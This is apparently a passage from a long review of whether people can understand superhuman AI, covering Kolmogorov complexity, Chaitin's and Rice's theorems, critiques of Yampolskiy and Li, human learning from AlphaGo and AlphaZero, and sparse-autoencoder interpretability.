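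Being unable to predict something does not mean being unable to understand it afterwards. Predicting a move requires finding it among all the alternatives, whereas someone trying to understand it can start from the move and ask what it achieves. People who are stuck on a crossword clue often see why the answer is right as soon as someone tells them. Physicists understand the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, and can write down its equations of motion, but they cannot forecast its swings for long because the smallest error in measuring how it starts grows very quickly.

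Vinge's wall is a limit on what people can foresee, and his argument does not show that people beyond it would be unable to understand what was happening. This is little help to people who must decide in advance whether to let an AI carry out its plan, since an explanation given afterwards may come too late.

### Processes with too many steps

People may also know exactly what a computer is doing and still be unable to follow it. Humphreys (2009) writes in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that science has pushed people "away from the centre" by relying on methods that exceed their abilities. He calls the problem of how people can evaluate such methods the anthropocentric predicament.

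Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people. A process is opaque to an agent X in this stronger sense if "the nature of X" makes it impossible for X ever to know all the relevant elements. No individual or group could examine and justify every step of such a process.

In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro points out that ordinary epistemic opacity depends on what a person currently knows and may disappear as they learn. Essential opacity depends only on the person's capacities, which he assumes do not change over time. He also argues that both kinds come in degrees, since two people may have different capacities and one process may exceed a person's capacities by more than another does. Cognitive enhancement would change those capacities, so a process could be essentially opaque to an unaided person but not to an enhanced one. Showing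 that a process is essentially opaque to people today would therefore establish permanent opacity only for people without enhancement.

Opacity can also disappear without any change in the person. Two critics of Humphreys, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, had suggested that mathematicians might one day find functions that solve equations people can now handle only by computer. Humphreys replied that the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would then disappear. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, at five seconds each, would take about 58 days without a break. But the first and last numbers add up to 1,000,001, as do the second and second-last, and so on for 500,000 pairs. This pairing both gives the total, 500,000 × 1,000,001 = 500,000,500,000, and explains it.

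Sometimes a complete record of a process doesn't contain the concepts people need to understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Nobody would know how to recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it produced. Physicists already had those concepts from elsewhere, but Humphreys adds that some simulations of many interacting agents produce large-scale patterns that scientists have to invent new descriptions for. They would never have found these patterns without running the simulation.

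In 2021 Humphreys extended his account to neural networks, whose opacity he called representational. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, he meant that people know little about how networks construct their models and that nobody can tell how the finished model represents its subject. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that the complexity of the learning process may be a major reason people do not understand that process. Since the trained network is a direct product of learning, a better account of learning would probably also help explain the network.

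### Counting short descriptions

The pairing trick works because the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 follow a rule. Kolmogorov complexity measures exactly how far a rule can shorten a description. For a string of symbols x, it is written K(x) and is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string that repeats "01" 500,000 times is a million digits long, but a one-line program prints it. For a record of a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the record. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by no more than the length of a translator between the languages, which is the same for every string.

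A short count shows that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Take all the strings of n binary digits, or bits.

1. There are 2<sup>n</sup> of them.
2. A program that is more than 10 bits shorter has at most n − 11 bits. The number of such programs is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>n−11</sup>, which adds up to 2<sup>n−10</sup> − 1.
3. Each program prints at most one string.
4. So the share of strings that anyone can shorten by more than 10 bits is less than 2<sup>n−10</sup> / 2<sup>n</sup>, or 1 in 1,024.

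For example, there are 1,048,576 20-bit strings but only 1,023 programs of nine bits or fewer. By the same reasoning, fewer than one in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

The count treats all strings as equally likely, as if they were generated by coin tosses. Computer files aren't random like this, which is why ordinary compression software works well on English text.

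Kolmogorov complexity is also an imperfect measure of how hard something is to understand. A short program can print the first million digits of pi, but most people who read it will not learn why those digits have anything to do with circles. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientists Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, who made the same criticism and proposed a separate measure of how difficult a string is to comprehend. Conversely, the positions of all the molecules in a glass of water have an enormous Kolmogorov complexity, yet people understand a good deal about the water from its temperature and pressure. They do this by ignoring nearly all the detail that a program printing the positions has to reproduce.

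### Chaitin's theorem

Most strings have no short description, but there is a limit to how often this can be proved for a particular string. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that a formal system that never proves anything false can prove that a string has no short description for only finitely many strings.

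1. Write a program that goes through every possible proof in the system, stops at the first one that establishes "K(s) is greater than 20,000" for some string s, and prints s.
2. Suppose that this program, with the axioms and the search instructions, takes 10,000 bits. The number 20,000 takes another 15, for a total of 10,015.
3. If the search ever succeeds, a program of 10,015 bits will have printed a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.
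4. So the search never succeeds, and the system contains no proof that any particular string has a complexity above 20,000 bits.

By the counting argument, nearly all strings of 30,000 bits have a complexity above 20,000. The system can prove that many such strings exist, but it cannot prove that any particular string is one of them. A stronger set of axioms raises the bound but does not remove it.

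It is hard to prove that an AI's behaviour has no short explanation, because nobody can use the axioms of standard set theory to prove that a particular behaviour needs a description longer than a certain bound. That bound is tiny compared with a network of billions of weights, since a program that searches through all the proofs in set theory fits into a few pages of code. Somebody who finds a short description, however, can simply show it.

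But Chaitin's theorem gives no reason to think that a short description exists, and no general method can find the shortest one, so a short description might exist without anyone ever finding it. The theorem does allow a weaker kind of proof, that no short program works within a fixed number of steps. A computer could in principle prove this by trying every short program. There are about 2<sup>10,000</sup> programs of 10,000 bits, so nobody will ever complete a brute-force search of them.

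### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the number 7 at some point. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose someone had a test that could always tell whether a program will print 7. They could take any program, delete its instructions to print, and add a last line that prints 7. The altered program would print 7 if and only if the original one stops. The test would therefore decide whether any program stops, which contradicts Turing's result, so no such test can exist.

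The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but leaves open whether people can analyse any given one. Anyone can see that the one-line program "print 7" prints 7, and programmers often prove that a particular program has some property they need.

In a companion paper on the unpredictability of AI, Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem alongside Stephen Wolfram's notion of computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. Running them is often feasible. A fixed network that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a laptop can try them all. With 100 such inputs there are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that tried a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. The barrier in that case is opacity of length, meaning that the computation is too long to finish. Rice's theorem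 is irrelevant to it, because trying every input would eventually give the right answer.

Rice's theorem is more relevant to an AI system that can add to its own memory without limit or write and run new programs. No checker can work for every such system, but people can still refuse to use systems they have been unable to analyse.

### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy's 2019 paper applies several of these results to superintelligent systems that act in new and unrestricted domains. He accepts that people can fully understand simple programs, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. His first claim is that some decisions of superintelligent systems are unexplainable, for the reason that his mortgage example illustrates. In general form, the argument runs as follows:

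1. A decision by a large network depends on billions of weights and a great many features of the input.
2. An exact explanation has to report all of them, so it amounts to a copy of the network and enlightens nobody.
3. A simpler explanation leaves out things that contributed to the decision, so it is not completely accurate.
4. Therefore no explanation of the decision is both accurate and comprehensible.

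The second step is the weak point, because a network's size does not by itself make an exact explanation long. Suppose a network with a million weights sorts numbers into odd and even, and an examination shows that only the last digit ever affects the output. The short explanation "It outputs 'even' when the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" then gives every output exactly.

Yampolskiy supports the step with the counting argument. He encodes the decision, the data and the model together as one very long whole number, and treats an explanation as a shorter encoding that loses nothing relevant. Some whole numbers provably have no shorter encoding. His conclusion also requires that the numbers encoding a superintelligence's decisions be among them, which he does not prove. He objects that an AI that made only decisions it could explain would not be making the best ones, but this assumes that the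 best decision is sometimes unexplainable, which is the point in dispute.

Yampolskiy also argues that AI systems will be unable to explain themselves because people cannot either. People are bad at saying how they recognise faces, and in experiments, split-brain patients make up reasons for what they have just done. He also cites a theorem by the computer scientist A. Charlesworth that no agent can meet a certain strict, deductive standard of comprehending itself. He presents the next step as a plausible inference, calling it "reasonable to conclude" that a system that doesn't comprehend itself cannot explain itself. This inference is about self-knowledge, so it doesn't rule out study by others. Psychologists, for example, can study how people recognise faces even though those people cannot explain it.

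The second claim, incomprehensibility, is that certain decisions have no fully accurate explanation that any human could completely understand. Yampolskiy gives three main arguments for it.

He starts with scores on the GRE, an American exam for graduate study, on which applicants in the mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part and applicants in history average 148. He infers that each concept requires some minimum level of intelligence, and that people could not understand one that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. This is a weak plausibility argument. IQ scores rank people against one another, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and do not measure the difficulty of ideas. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare with. The GRE scores describe who applies to each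 subject and do not show what a historian could learn with more time.

The next argument comes from the theory of automata, which are simple mathematical models of computing machines. A machine with three internal states and no other memory cannot reliably check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It may have read zero, one, two or three a's when the first b arrives. Because it has only three states, at least two of these four cases leave it in the same state, so it treats them alike and gets one wrong. A machine that can store a count without limit can do the check. Yampolskiy compares people, who can hold about seven items in short-term memory, with an AI that could hold a trillion.

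The comparison uses a proven result about automata but is not itself a proof. The AI's memory is also finite, so it too would fail on a long enough string, while a person can write the count down. Yampolskiy grants that people would belong to the same class of machine if they had infinite time. The remaining difference is a practical one in speed and memory, though it may be enormous. This difference supports opacity of length, but it would support opacity of concept only if some ideas could not be broken into parts small enough for human memory.

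Finally, Yampolskiy appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements about the whole numbers unprovable. He matches AI decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He then notes that the matching need not preserve meaning, but if it doesn't, the conclusion doesn't follow. We could also number the decisions and match decision n with the statement "n + 0 = n". Every one of those statements has an easy proof, so the same method would show that every decision has an explanation. Gödel's theorem also concerns a fixed set of axioms, and a statement unprovable from one set may be provable from another.

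### The intelligence horizon

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, which Xiu Li of ByteDance wrote in February 2026, tries to derive a limit on understanding from physics. In outline, the argument has five steps:

1. Any thinking system is a physical object, with finite memory, computing power and energy.
2. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 of heat, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.
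3. A system with a maximum power P can therefore erase at most Pt / (k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2) bits in a time t.
4. This number, B, is also the greatest Kolmogorov complexity that a single step of the system's thinking can have.
5. The steps within the bound make up the system's "intelligence horizon". A superintelligence with a much larger B could grasp in one step what a person can experience only as an opaque process.

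The first three steps are standard physics, and laboratory experiments have confirmed Landauer's principle. Li's abstract describes the bound on thought as proved, but the body of the paper introduces it as a postulate, and it does not follow from the physics. Landauer's principle concerns the bits a computation erases, not the length of a program, which is the subject of Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can erase a vast number of bits if it runs long enough.

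The bound is also too high to explain why people cannot understand a language model. Li gives the brain a power of 20 watts, which at body temperature works out at about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. A language model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up about 10<sup>11</sup> bits, so if B were what limits human thought, a person could take in some 60 billion such models every second. The actual limit must be much tighter, such as the size of working memory, and psychologists have to establish it by experiment.

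Li's prediction that people could check a superintelligence's strategy but never understand it applies only if the strategy is "algorithmically irreducible", meaning that nobody can divide it into steps within the human bound. Li offers little evidence that any real strategy meets this condition. The only example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first thought was a mistake and later recognised as decisive. Chaitin's theorem also implies that nobody could prove that a particular strategy has no description shorter than some very large length.

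Other parts of the paper suggest a more hopeful conclusion. Li begins by observing that people can understand the physical world only because they can ignore most of its detail, as when they predict how a gas will expand without following each particle. Li also argues that a limited mind can represent something very complex by dividing it into parts and recombining them. The argument does not show that these methods would fail when applied to AI.

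The history of astronomy is also evidence against a general rule that interpretability must fall as predictions improve, the rule that concludes the case about superintelligence in Li's paper. Johannes Kepler described each planet's path with a single ellipse, which was simpler and more accurate than the combined circles astronomers had used before. Greater accuracy makes a model harder to understand only when the remaining errors come from details that follow no simple pattern. This may well be true of much human behaviour, but people have to check case by case.

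### Short descriptions of trained networks

We can show that the weights of some trained networks are far from random. Suppose a program learns a board game by playing against itself. Its training code, the rules of the game and the starting value for its random-number generator take up one megabyte, or 8 million bits. The finished network has 50 million weights of 32 bits each, or 1.6 billion bits in total. Rerunning the training under identical conditions gives exactly the same weights. The training program is therefore a complete description of the network, and the network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 8 million bits, or half a percent of its length. By the counting argument, a string of coin tosses could almost never be compressed that much.

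However, the training program does not explain how the network plays. It describes how to produce the weights, and using it requires an immense calculation. A short program that generates a network can leave people as puzzled as the program for pi does. They also need a description they can follow, and the theorems do not show whether one exists.

A language model may be different, because its description includes its training data. That text can take up far more space than the model's weights, so the same calculation gives no useful bound. Some of what the model learns may also have no short rule behind it. English has roughly 200 irregular verbs, for example, and speakers have to memorize separately that the past tense of "go" is "went". A model that stores billions of such facts could have a very high Kolmogorov complexity without containing anything a person would find mysterious, since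 anyone could look up the facts one at a time. But the mathematics does not rule out that the model might also contain long irregular patterns that can't be split into separate facts so easily.

None of these theorems shows that a given piece of AI behaviour lacks a short explanation. Finding such an explanation would settle the question for that behaviour, but years of searching without success would not, because researchers may have missed one that exists.

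## What people have learned from superhuman game programs, 1997–2025

Board games have given people their longest experience with systems that outplay them. Chess players have studied stronger programs since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and Go players have done so since 2016. Players keep records of their games, so researchers can measure whether they have learned anything from the programs.

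Kasparov first reacted with disbelief when Deep Blue built up a positional advantage in the second game of their 1997 match and then left him no counterplay. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) recounts that he accused IBM of cheating and stood by the accusation for nearly twenty years.

### Perfect play without a plan

For chess positions with only a few pieces, an endgame tablebase is better than a strong program. It lists, for every arrangement of those pieces, who wins with best play and how many moves it takes. A computer builds the table backwards, marking every checkmate, then every position where one move gives checkmate, then every position where all the defender's moves lead to one of those, and so on. Five given pieces can stand on the board in at most 64<sup>5</sup> ways, or about 1.07 billion, which a computer can work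 through.

One such ending is king and two bishops against king and knight. For more than a century, players believed that the defender could often draw by setting up a particular formation near a corner. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a tablebase to show that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate. Strong players can check every move of such a win against the table, but for long stretches they cannot state a plan behind the moves, only that each one brings the win closer.

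A tablebase is fully open to inspection, and anyone who has it can predict perfect play, but players lack a description short enough to use without the table. King and rook against king is an exception. Beginners learn to confine the lone king to a shrinking rectangle and drive it to the edge. This can take longer than perfect play, which needs at most 16 moves, but it always works, and they can explain why. The program that builds a tablebase is also short, but it doesn't help someone sitting at the board.

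Tablebases do not cover positions with many pieces, so players have to rely on engines there. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, writes that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain an engine's choice in a complex position, and that people trust the move because the engine wins. This is an essayist's observation and has not been measured in the essay, but the most famous move in computer Go fits it well.

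### Move 37

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. One network had learned from human games to estimate how likely a strong player was to choose each move. In March 2016, on move 37 of the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one. Players normally make this move on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Players were traditionally taught that a fifth-line shoulder hit was too generous because it lets the opponent take more territory along the side.

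*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing its move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The move was unusual because it was both unlikely and good. About 325 points on the board were empty, and a strong player would have considered only a handful of them, so many other moves must also have had tiny probabilities, but nearly all of those would have been bad.

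The professional player Michael Redmond, commentating in English, said he could not tell whether AlphaGo's move was good or bad, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo a few months earlier, said he had never seen a human play such a move and called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game.

Players later explained that the stone gave up territory at the side in return for influence over the centre, and that it proved well placed some fifty moves later, when fighting that had begun in the lower left corner reached it. This explanation uses only ideas that Go players already had. But every shoulder hit on the fifth line trades territory for influence, including the bad ones. A player cannot learn from that description why the trade was worth making in that position, or where to make it next time. The part about the later fighting relies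 on hindsight.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses move 37 as its main example of knowledge that only machines have. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that superhuman play can come from sheer computing power, from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people lack. The move itself does not show which of these produced it. If AlphaGo's search found it by examining many continuations, move 37 may be an example of opacity of length, with no unknown concept behind it.

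In the fourth game, Lee found a move that AlphaGo had also estimated a human would play with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and he went on to win. So even when a human is very unlikely to play a move, a human may still be able to find it.

### How human Go changed

Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and shown him that he needed to study Go more. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version and said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". As Gobet and Sala point out, that version lost 89–11 a few months later to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing itself.

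*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to predict results. No human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual formula, a difference of 1,285 points means that the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600.

People did improve, however. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two. The human move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's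 gives 52%, the score is 97.

The scores changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to create a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the data. Before superhuman programs, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, leaving novel moves only about 0.09 points lower.

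Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers left these out, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement.
- By move 21, 99% of opening sequences were new to the data, so players could hardly have memorised what to do next. Quality still rose in moves 21 to 50.
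- Players also improved in the replies they made just after an opponent had departed from the program's best line.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the data, dated just before superhuman programs appeared. The rise in novelty hardly changed, although any novel sequence that players had copied from those games would no longer have counted as new.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely. But they all use KataGo as the judge, so a player who picked up its preferences would score higher even where those preferences made no difference to the result. KataGo is a good judge because it plays so well, but it can be wrong.

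A natural experiment gives stronger evidence than timing alone that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on chess and Go, reports that Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also covers a study by Choi and others, in which move quality rose by about half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release in 2017. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years, and younger players improved much more than older ones.

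The levelling off may mean that players quickly learned all they could, or that they need better teaching to learn more. These studies do not distinguish between the two explanations. They also measure only the quality of moves. Playing well in unfamiliar positions is evidence of understanding, because it means applying an idea to new cases, but the studies do not test whether players can explain their moves or say when an idea would fail.

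### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself without any human games, and then taught those concepts to grandmasters. An earlier preprint of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), contains further details.

AlphaZero has a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that explores continuations. The researchers assumed that when the search picks one line of play over another, it often does so because of some concept that leaves a trace in the network's activations. They looked for that trace as follows:

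1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which the final version and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves.
2. For each position, they took the line that the search preferred and several lines that it rated clearly worse.
3. They recorded the activations at each step t, writing z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> for the preferred line and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for a worse one.
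4. They looked for a list of numbers v, one for each activation, such that v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step. The dot means multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding up the results.
5. Among the lists that qualified, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This makes most of the entries zero.

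Suppose three activations are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one. The list v = (0, 1, 0) uses only the second activation, so it gives 5 for the first line and 3 for the second. That activation may track something the better plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. A list of zeros would also satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the difference has to exceed some margin. The researchers call v a concept vector, and in the main layer they studied it has 16,384 entries.

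The researchers first checked that the method could find concepts people already have. The inequalities held in 92% of test cases for strategic themes from a standard set of chess exercises, and in 76% for concepts programmed into the engine Stockfish.

They also looked for signs of anything new in AlphaZero's games. They ran 17,184 positions from its games and the same number from human games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations varied in. In that layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, about 5% fewer. The counts for the positions themselves were nearly equal, at 728 and 730. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack, but a direction in the activations need not be a concept that anyone could use.

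### Two filters

The search for vectors produced many candidates, including known concepts and patterns that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first filtered them for teachability. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. They counted a concept as teachable if the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

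The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector, first from directions found in human games and then from directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the better match no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 out of every 1,000 candidates.

They then selected positions to use as puzzles. They left out those that tablebases already solve and those where AlphaZero's assessment was unreliable.

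### Teaching the grandmasters

The grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part. They first spent two hours solving puzzles without help, then had an hour to study AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles and two hours to solve new ones. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody named or described the concepts to the players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments gave the wrong reason for it.

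| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. Because each change was a whole number of puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement but much weaker than the published figure implies.

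The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The grandmasters may have improved because the first puzzles taught them to expect strange moves, or because the second set was easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. Schut and colleagues raise the first possibility and describe the study as a proof of concept. They compared their student networks with others trained on random AlphaZero positions. An equivalent control for people would be a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

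The players' comments give a better idea of what they learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, which later let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained what it provoked. The same player's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

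Every part of that plan has a name in ordinary chess, but the combination was unfamiliar, as was the judgement that it worked in this position. The researchers described the concept as best they could, but warned that their description might not capture all of it. The player had learned from examples to find some of the moves, even though nobody had fully stated the idea. This is some way short of complete understanding, but the player now had some grasp of the concept.

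### What the filters left out

The study suggests that people can learn some of what superhuman programs have discovered. It cannot show that they can learn all of it, because the researchers selected concepts for teachability before showing them to grandmasters. This would have excluded any concept that no student could learn.

The study also does not show that people cannot learn the rejected 97.6% of concepts. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the requirement that the student not already know the concept, so it may include many concepts that earlier versions of AlphaZero already had. Some of the rejected vectors were probably noise. Because the student was a neural network, a person might learn something that it could not, or the reverse. To find out what people can learn, researchers would have to teach them a sample of the rejected concepts. They would also have to look beyond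 the study's simple vectors, since a network may represent some concepts in more complicated ways.

Even some concepts that passed were hard to teach. One involved valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. The preprint suggests that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples. The players had only an hour to study all their concepts, so failure to learn one is weak evidence that it is beyond them.

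The preprint also acknowledges that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for people, partly because AlphaZero can calculate so much more. In one puzzle, AlphaZero kept the queens on the board in a position where a human would worry about an attack on the king, because its search had found a tactical defence. The grandmaster understood the defence on seeing it and called it "quite hard to spot", so the difficulty lay in the calculation rather than in a missing concept.

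Other differences arise because the players and the program have different goals. In a drawn position, AlphaZero made a move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster understood the move but found it odd, because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero was trained on the assumption that its opponent was equally strong, so it had no reason to prefer those moves.

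AlphaGo Zero provides some evidence of how much superhuman play depends on calculation. When DeepMind tested its network without search, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, well below the best human players. Any concepts the network had were not enough for superhuman play without search, but they could still have included some that people lack.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) tested transfer outside board games. Successive generations of participants solved puzzles about routes through networks, and learned by watching and repeating the moves of earlier players. Some of those earlier players were programs that deliberately accepted losses for larger gains later. People adopted this strategy, described it in their own words and passed it on. The experiment suggests that a machine's discovery can last in a human population if it is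 learnable and clearly better than what people do already. But most people can grasp this particular strategy once they have seen it work.

Teaching may also improve. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that game-playing models can now justify their moves in English, which could help players with ideas that Schut and colleagues could convey only through examples. But a fluent justification can still be as vague as "influence in return for territory". Players would learn more from one that helped them tell good fifth-line shoulder hits from bad ones in unfamiliar positions.

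## What interpretability research has made visible, 2018–2026

The study of AlphaZero found chess concepts by looking for directions in the program's activations. Interpretability researchers do much the same with language models, which have to represent things such as people, places, grammar and computer code. A method from 2018, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, starts from a concept that people already have, such as stripes. Researchers collect images with and without stripes, find a direction in a network's activations that separates the two groups, and measure how much a small step in that direction changes the network's answer.

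Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that many such methods need someone to specify the concept in advance. Much of the research that followed those methods has tried to find out what a network represents without starting from a list of concepts.

### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Researchers often can't work out what a network is doing by checking what activates each of its units, or neurons, one at a time. For example, in 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

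The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in the feature's direction. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the network treats negative readings as zero, only A remains. When A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B each appear at half their true strength. The scheme therefore works best when features rarely occur together, and most of the things a text could mention are absent from any given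 sentence.

Someone who watches only the first neuron sees −0.5 whether B or C is present, because the information is in the layer as a whole rather than in any single neuron.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the overlapping features. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations h at one layer.
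2. An encoder turns each h into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero. Each number is the strength of one feature.
3. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results, which gives a reconstruction ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f<sub>i</sub> as small as possible. The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets its weight.
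5. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a label.

In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract up to 34 million features from one of its models, including one that responded to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. The features' labels are still human guesses. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves", because somebody has to interpret their output. Anthropic was still developing the method in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a variant called the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

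### What a good reconstruction can miss

Researchers often report the quality of a reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. To calculate it, they divide the average squared error of the reconstruction by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0.

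A high score can be misleading. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 10 when the text is about sport and −10 when it is about cooking. The second is 1 when the right reply is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and the network's reply depends only on the second. If all four combinations are equally common, the mean is (0, 0) and the average squared distance from it is 10² + 1² = 101.

| Reconstruction keeps | Average squared error | Variance explained | Replies preserved |
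|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first activation | 1 | 1 − 1/101, about 99% | None, except by chance |
| Only the second activation | 100 | 1 − 100/101, about 1% | All |

A stricter test replaces the original activations with the reconstruction and measures how well the network still predicts text. OpenAI ran this test on GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. Without the information that the features left out, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computation.

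### Testing whether a feature causes behaviour

A feature may be active whenever a behaviour occurs without helping to cause it. To test whether it does, researchers remove the feature, strengthen it or swap it for another, and run the network again. When Anthropic greatly strengthened a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

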